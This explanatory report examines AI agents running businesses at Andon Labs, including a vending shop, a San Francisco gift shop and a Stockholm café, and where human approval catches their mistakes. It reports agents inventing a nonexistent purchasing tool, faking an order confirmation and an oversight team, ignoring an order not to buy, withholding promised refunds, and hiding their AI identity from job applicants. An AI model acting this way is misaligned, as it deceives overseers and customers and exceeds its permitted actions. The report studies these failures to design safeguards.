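A second customer, Ben, asked for 1,000 of these credits for $1,000. The agent first took this to mean $1,000 of credit for $1,000. When Ben told it to do the maths correctly, it congratulated him on buying $50,000 of credit, then let him pay for the purchase with $1,000 of that credit. At one customer's request, the agent was also scoring customers on trust and business in every message, and it gave Ben ten out of ten for both.

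No approval gate stopped any of this, because selling credit required no purchase, email or physical work. Andon Labs counts a direct loss of $49,000, although the shop would have lost money only as Ben spent the credit, and a person would then have seen the purchase orders. After somebody questioned the promotion's finances, the agent calculated that it had sold goods costing about $493,345 for $40. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders. Cancelling was easy because the buyers were colleagues who were mostly joking. Real customers would have been angry, and some might have demanded what the shop had promised.

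Human approval for purchases prevented a loss in another case. People had copied the Slack profile of an Andon Labs employee, and the agent, which saw only names, agreed to resell MacBooks for $5 each. Nobody placed the order, because the final purchase still needed a person. But this check came after the agent had made the promise, so it didn't protect the customer from disappointment.

To catch such promises earlier, a shop could keep a running total of what it stands to lose:

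exposure = cost of goods promised + unused credit − money received

The software could require approval whenever a new deal would raise this total above $200. Mark's $50 credit adds $49. Four such sales would bring the total to $196, so the fifth would need a person's approval. A limit on each sale might have failed to prevent the problem, since a single $50 credit looks harmless.

### The email to MIT

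Another customer pretended to have a budget of $1 million and asked the agent to find new language-processing algorithms. The agent drafted an email to a research laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describing the vending machine business as a services company that wanted to license algorithms for a client. A person reviewed the email and stopped it.

This was easy to catch, because anyone who knew the sender was a vending machine could see that the email made no sense. An email that orders 60 cases of cola when the shop needs six would be harder to catch. The reviewer would have to check the stock and recent sales, and she might skip that check after approving 50 sensible orders in a row.

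When The Cognitive Revolution's host asked where they would put human review if limited to one or two places, Backlund chose outgoing email first. An email can embarrass a firm or commit it to a deal, and nobody can reliably take it back. Reviewing email also takes little work when most of the conversation happens on Slack. But email review would not cover Slack, where the agent sold Ben his credit.

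### When nobody answers

Refunds had the opposite problem. Customers were asking for their money back, but the AI CEO, also running on Claude Sonnet 4, recorded more than 30 minutes without an answer from Andon Labs' staff, who paid refunds by hand. Its reasoning filled with capital letters and phrases such as "nuclear payment apocalypse", and it created many notes and tasks that had no practical use.

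Andon Labs regards this as part of a wider pattern in which models escalate their own language until they use their tools less efficiently. Waiting for human approval doesn't affect every agent this way, but the case shows that it can do more than delay the customer, since an agent that can't proceed may make things worse while it waits.

An agent can keep working after its supervisors go home. Suppose people answer approval requests from nine to five on weekdays, and requests arrive evenly through the week. About 76 percent will arrive when nobody is there, and the average wait across all requests will be about 15 hours, even if people answer instantly during working hours. Office snack buyers mostly ask during the day, so they would wait less, but an agent that researches suppliers overnight would regularly have to wait for approval.

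Petersson and Backlund argue that people will become severe bottlenecks as agents get faster, and that firms will then stop using human approval. They founded Andon Labs on this belief, so their forecast isn't neutral. How much a delay matters depends on what is being approved. A two-hour wait for approval hardly matters when ordering a tungsten cube that takes four days to arrive, but a customer who has paid for a drink she never got will find it ridiculous.

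The amount at stake also matters, as it did for Amazon's receipts. If 5 percent of refund requests are unjustified, checking a $4 refund saves at most 20 cents on average, while checking a $2,000 refund saves up to $100. The software could therefore pay small refunds immediately, as the coffee kiosk does, but with a daily limit on their total.

For the rest, the firm has to decide what the agent does when nobody answers. The agent could send one reminder, pass the case to a second person after an hour and then turn to other work. Silence should never count as approval for a large purchase, because someone could then get an expensive cube by asking for it at midnight, when nobody is likely to answer.

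### The purchasing tool that didn't exist

An agent running on GPT-5 claimed to have a tool that filled an Amazon shopping cart. It said the tool logged into the company's account, chose the product and address, and stopped at the last page so a person could click "Place Your Order". It said this kept spending under the finance department's control.

Backlund suspected that no such tool existed and asked for details. The agent gave a technical name and a list of inputs. When he warned that Andon Labs might replace its model or shut it down, it offered to stop filling carts but never admitted that it hadn't filled any.

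The story was more plausible because a person did have to make the final purchase. Backlund could tell it was false because he had helped to build the system. A shop manager who hadn't might have believed that the software had already checked the product and the address, and made the purchase with less care. Managers should therefore find out what an agent can do from the list of tools its developers gave it, and what it has done from the system's records.

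Other agents also invented evidence of human oversight. One made up a safety inspection report and a pricing team of four named people, and claimed that at least two of them reviewed every price. Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that another agent, when asked to prove it had placed an order, emailed itself a fake confirmation and forwarded it to Andon Labs. A reviewer can't rely on the agent's own documents to catch its lies, so she has to get the order confirmation from the supplier.

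### Fewer approvals

The agents have since gained more freedom to spend. Globes' *זה מה שקרה כשסוכן AI מונה לנהל את מכונת החטיפים במשרד* reports that in a Wall Street Journal trial, people at first approved every order, but the agent could later make single purchases of up to $80 from a starting budget of $1,000. The shop lost more than $1,000 during the trial.

Such a limit caps the size of each mistake but not the number, since 12 purchases of $80 would use up $960. Petersson described an agent with about $1,600 that tried to buy five items at $500 each. When the software rejected the order for lack of money, the agent bought three and had about $100 left. A firm could prevent this by also blocking any purchase that would take the balance below a reserve.

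By 2026 Andon Labs' agents could check out on Amazon themselves. Backlund told Latent Space that Seymour Cash once ordered Claudius not to buy something, but Claudius had already started the checkout and completed it before reading the message. The order was only a chat message, so nothing forced Claudius to read it before paying. An effective approval gate would have to block payment at checkout until the supervisor agreed.

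People at Andon Labs also read the logs less thoroughly than before. Backlund said that they now skim the logs on Slack, sometimes have models search them, and probably miss things.

Petersson is much more confident in the agents than he was in 2025. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him as saying of the vending business, "I don't actually think humans can do much better". Andon Labs has also opened a shop and a café managed by AI. But Petersson told Latent Space that models still did far worse than a decent human in Andon Labs' simulated vending business.

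A test at Fortune magazine also gave mixed results. About 25 editors and reporters asked an Andon Labs agent to buy supplies for a conference. It refused several improper requests, including one supported by a forged letter. But it lost track of several orders and recorded some items as bought when they weren't. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods barely arrived in time. An approval gate would not have prevented the missing purchases, because the agent never asked for approval to make them.

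The same gap could hurt customers in another way. The agents of 2025 usually gave away too much, but some later Claude models have been stingy in simulations. In one run described in the Latent Space interview, Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a $3.50 refund for a faulty product, after considering in its reasoning whether it could save the money, and never paid. According to Petersson, later Claude models kept doing this, while recent models from OpenAI and Google rarely did. The simulation scored models on the money they made, and they may have detected that no real customer was involved, so a real shop might have fewer such cases.

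A person who approves outgoing refunds would never see a refund the agent decided not to send. To find it, the shop would have to compare the refunds its agent promised in chats with the payments customers received.

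## Andon Market and Andon Café: staff who work under an AI manager

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened two businesses whose AI agents hire and manage people. An agent called Luna runs Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, and one called Mona runs Andon Café in Stockholm. The employees are often the first to see an agent's mistakes, but they have to correct their own manager, and it may not retain what they tell it.

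### Two businesses and the people in them

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease in San Francisco, gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026). Luna chose the brand, opening hours and stock, which includes books, candles and games, and it sets the prices. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) compares its role to a chief executive's. Luna watches the shop through security cameras and has its own email and telephone line.

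The Next Web reports that Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports Claude Opus 4.8. Luna may have run on each in different months, because Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* that the company would switch to better models as they came out.

Luna first hired two full-time workers, according to Fortune (2026). They greet customers and restock the shelves, and Luna sends them tasks on Slack. Customers order by talking to Luna on a wired blue telephone. Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay. If Luna cancels a shift, people at the company sort out the wages, according to a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's report.

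Mona, the café's AI manager, started work on 18 April and runs on Google's Gemini. It chose the coffee supplier, set the menu prices, hired the baristas, kept the accounts and applied for food permits. Business Today (2026) claims that most customers don't know the manager is an AI, but Euronews (2026) reports that many come because they are curious about it. If Euronews is right, early sales are a poor guide to later ones.

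Andon Market's blog post *On Running a Real Business*, written in Luna's name, says that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asks its human overseers, whom it calls "the Board", when a tool breaks or it is uncertain about strategy. Luna therefore won't ask for help with a problem it hasn't recognised.

### Correction from below

In its first week of ordering, Mona bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the baristas said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas now display its strangest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf that customers can see. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes these episodes from Andon Labs' own account.

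The baristas were well placed to catch these mistakes because they work in the kitchen and know what it contains. But they couldn't prevent the purchase if they first saw the eggs when they were delivered. If Mona had been required to send them a draft of each food order, they could have made the same remark about the stove before the café paid for the eggs.

In San Francisco, Luna scheduled too few people for busy weekends, but the decision changed after a discussion with "the team", which may include people from Andon Labs as well as the shop's staff. Luna also ordered 1,000 toilet covers for the staff bathroom and put the 999 it didn't need on the shop floor.

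Employees have good reason to report a mistake that makes their own work harder, such as understaffing, but much less reason to correct a manager who is too lenient. One worker told Pirate Wires that this was the easiest job he had ever had, and called Luna "a damn near non-entity" (*the first human fired by ai*, 2026). Another, Felix Carson, described the work to Time as "nauseating" but said he needed it, according to Mint's *In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San Francisco retail store*. A worker who needs the job might also hesitate to contradict the agent that manages him.

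Other mistakes are hard for an individual employee to see. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, links to an April article headlined with an accusation that Luna paid female employees less. With so few staff, a pay gap could reflect different jobs or hours, but an employee could object to it only if she knew what her colleagues earned.

Luna can also watch the staff on camera, while they can't necessarily read its logs. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-written summary of press reports, lists surveillance of employees and false statements about what Luna had done in the shop. Employees can contradict a false statement about the shelves in front of them, but they would find it harder to contradict one about an email to a supplier.

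### Do the corrections last?

A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at a time, so an agent that runs for months has to save notes elsewhere and look them up when they become relevant. A barista's correction has a lasting effect only if the agent does both.

Luna has had trouble finding its own documents. The day after the shop opened, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask somebody to come in. Later, the employee handbook it had written "disappeared" from its memory, in Andon Labs' words. But Luna found it when Andon Labs told it to search, so the text must still have been in storage. Nothing in the daily messages had prompted Luna to look for the handbook before then.

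This kind of memory makes corrections unreliable even if the agent usually looks at its notes. Suppose Mona has a note that the café has no stove, and looks it up for 90 percent of food orders. Over 20 orders, the chance that it misses the note at least once is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

so the baristas would have to keep checking. If the ordering software itself rejected food that needs a stove, it wouldn't matter whether Mona remembered. To find out whether the baristas' corrections lasted, Andon Labs could count the unusable items in each month's deliveries. Luna's trouble with the rota and the handbook is a reason to doubt that they did.

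Luna's instructions to staff can fail too. It once approved an employee's request to buy snacks with the company card, then withdrew its approval, but the employee bought them anyway. A block on the card would have prevented the purchase, just as a block at checkout would have stopped Claudius's forbidden order in Project Vend.

### Seventeen late arrivals in 23 shifts

Luna wrote the staff handbook after Andon Labs asked whether the shop had basic rules. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a formal written warning, and further lateness after that could lead to shorter hours or dismissal.

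One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts and, while working alone on a Sunday, opened the shop 68 minutes late. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* quotes messages in which the employee told Luna to expect them at 10:45, and Luna replied "no problem at all" and explained that the first hour was always quiet. The employee clocked in at 11:08.

Luna's reply would have been reasonable for a first late arrival, but Luna needed to keep count. Someone late for 74 percent of shifts is late three times in about four shifts on average, and simple software could have flagged the third from the clock-in times. However, the handbook counted only unexcused lateness, and Luna had been excusing it, so the employee could fairly have argued that a morning Luna called "no problem" shouldn't count.

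Andon Labs eventually intervened. The table shows how Luna's position changed.

| What Luna had to go on | What it did |
|---|---|
| Separate messages about late arrivals | Excused them |
| The handbook, after Andon Labs told it to search its memory | Proposed a documented verbal warning |
| A staff member's statement that talks had already taken place, and a question about whether the employee was "the right fit" | Recommended dismissal |

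People at Andon Labs reviewed Luna's recommendation to dismiss the employee and carried it out. Luna had advised giving the news in a conversation, so a person had to deliver it. The dismissal took place in July, according to Time's account in The Indian Express article *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US* (2026), and Andon Labs announced it in August.

Another complaint, besides lateness, was that the employee once set out for another shop during a shift. Luna told them to "STOP" because nobody else was at the store. This incident can't have prompted the dismissal, because Luna described the separation as "already greenlit" in the log entry about it.

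### Did anyone warn the employee?

Press accounts disagree about Luna's warnings. The Next Web reports that Luna gave progressive warnings and arranged extra training for months. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) attributes the claim about repeated warnings to Andon Labs. Both seem to draw on the same Business Insider article, so they shouldn't count as independent accounts.

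The messages in Mint suggest the opposite. Luna issued no warning at first, and after rereading the handbook it wrote that there was "no prior formal step on file". Andon Labs told it about earlier talks with the employee only after that. Mint calls these talks formal, while The Indian Express calls them offline conversations.

Most likely, somebody had spoken to the employee in person and Luna had no record of it. If so, the employee may have known for weeks that the lateness was a problem. But the handbook describes a written warning, and a conversation isn't evidence that anybody gave one.

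Luna concluded from these talks that warnings hadn't worked, but it had just heard about the talks from the person asking whether the employee should stay. A careful manager would have asked for dates, notes and the employee's side before recommending dismissal. The people who reviewed the recommendation could have asked for them too.

### Who made the decision

Andon Labs announced this as the first case it knew of in which an AI boss had fired a human, but its own description of the exchange suggests that Luna played a smaller role. Petersson admitted to Time that the question about the right fit was "a leading question" that signalled the answer he wanted. Luna had proposed a verbal warning, but had also offered to go further if Andon Labs saw cause.

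Luna would probably have kept excusing the lateness if the company had not prompted it, and Andon Labs, as the legal employer, could have dismissed the employee without Luna's involvement. On this evidence, Andon Labs made the decision and Luna supplied a recommendation with reasons. The human review that followed was a weak check because the company had already indicated which recommendation it wanted.

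In the usual "liability sponge", a clerk takes the blame for software she couldn't control. An arrangement like this can reverse the roles, so that the software appears responsible for a choice that people steered, which an ordinary employer might find convenient.

Petersson defends the dismissal on other grounds, saying that a human manager would have fired the employee much sooner, that the policy was clear, and that Andon Labs would have stepped in if the decision had been illegal or unethical. He may well be right that most managers would have lost patience, but that bears on whether the dismissal was fair and doesn't make the decision Luna's.

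Andon Labs also replayed the scenario with other models. The most advanced reached the same verdict, while weaker ones were more hesitant. If the replays included the leading question, they may mainly show that strong models follow what the question suggests. The company could test this by leaving the question out of some runs and, in others, asking whether the employee deserved another chance. If the recommendation changed with the question, it would mostly reflect the human reviewer's own opinion.

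Andon Labs thought Luna moved too quickly to fill the vacancy when it recommended a candidate who was possibly underqualified and had missed the first interview.

### The money

Luna told KTVU soon after the opening that the shop could make a profit within three months. By late April the shop had lost about $13,000, and Luna estimated that it needed about $500 a day in sales to break even. The shop's bank balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, according to Time. Petersson told the magazine that Luna's management and business decisions had both contributed to the losses.

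The drop of $38,814 averages about $7,800 a month, slightly more than the rent of $7,500. If the rent comes out of this account, sales have covered most of the other costs. The remaining money would last about eight more months at that rate, but three years' rent comes to $270,000. The balance excludes the value of unsold stock, though the shop has too many candles and may not get much for its stock.

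An SFGate reporter visited the store in September. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) summed up the visit in its headline as "No Customers, Nothing Useful, And Losing Money Fast". One quiet visit doesn't show how many people shop there, but it is consistent with the falling balance.

The café was short of money within weeks. By May it had made more than $5,700 in sales, but less than $5,000 of its original budget remained, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). It could afford few more mistakes like the eggs. New cafés spend heavily at the start, so the low balance doesn't show that Mona runs the café worse than a person would.

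### Should a person approve what affects outsiders?

When it launched the shop, Andon Labs wrote that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", and added "For now". Its founders doubt that human approval can keep agents safe for long, because they expect firms to drop it once it slows the agents down. Petersson also expects AI systems to become employers. The Next Web argues that the protection at Andon Market depends on an unusual employer. Andon Labs studies AI failures for a living and can justify paying people to watch for them, while an ordinary shop would be tempted to save the money.

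The case for approval is strongest where an agent deals with people who never agreed to take part in an experiment. Luna offered some applicants a job after a single phone call of five to 15 minutes, and didn't always disclose that it was an AI unless they asked. Applicants who didn't know had no reason to ask for a person. When one applicant apologised for not being able to see the interviewer's face, Luna answered that it was an AI and had no face. Luna said that mentioning this in a job advert would "confuse candidates" and put good ones off.

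A person who reviewed the advert before Luna posted it could have added the missing sentence so that every applicant saw it. She would also have noticed that the painter Luna chose for the shopfront was in Afghanistan. If Luna sent 40 messages a day to outsiders and a reviewer spent 90 seconds on each, the work would take an hour a day. At $30 an hour, that would cost 6 percent of the $500 Luna needs to take in each day. If job decisions, first contacts and promises of money made up a quarter of the messages, reviewing only those would take 15 minutes.

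In June, two visitors from Beth Israel Deaconess, John Torous and Jill Noorily, tried to buy two mugs while Luna was offline, but nobody had authorised the employee at the counter to take their money. They spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna, which sent payment links that failed and instructions that contradicted each other, and sometimes didn't reply. The mugs arrived broken. An approval step wouldn't have helped, because the visitors needed to be handed over to an employee with permission to make the sale.

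The dismissal gives some support to the founders' doubts, since the people who approved it did little to check it independently. But the founders also warn that developers are training models to be more ruthless. If they are right, reviewers will have to stop dismissals that an agent proposes, whereas the reviewers at Andon Market encouraged one that the agent hadn't proposed. In both situations, employees would be protected by a right to appeal to someone who took no part in the conversation with the agent.
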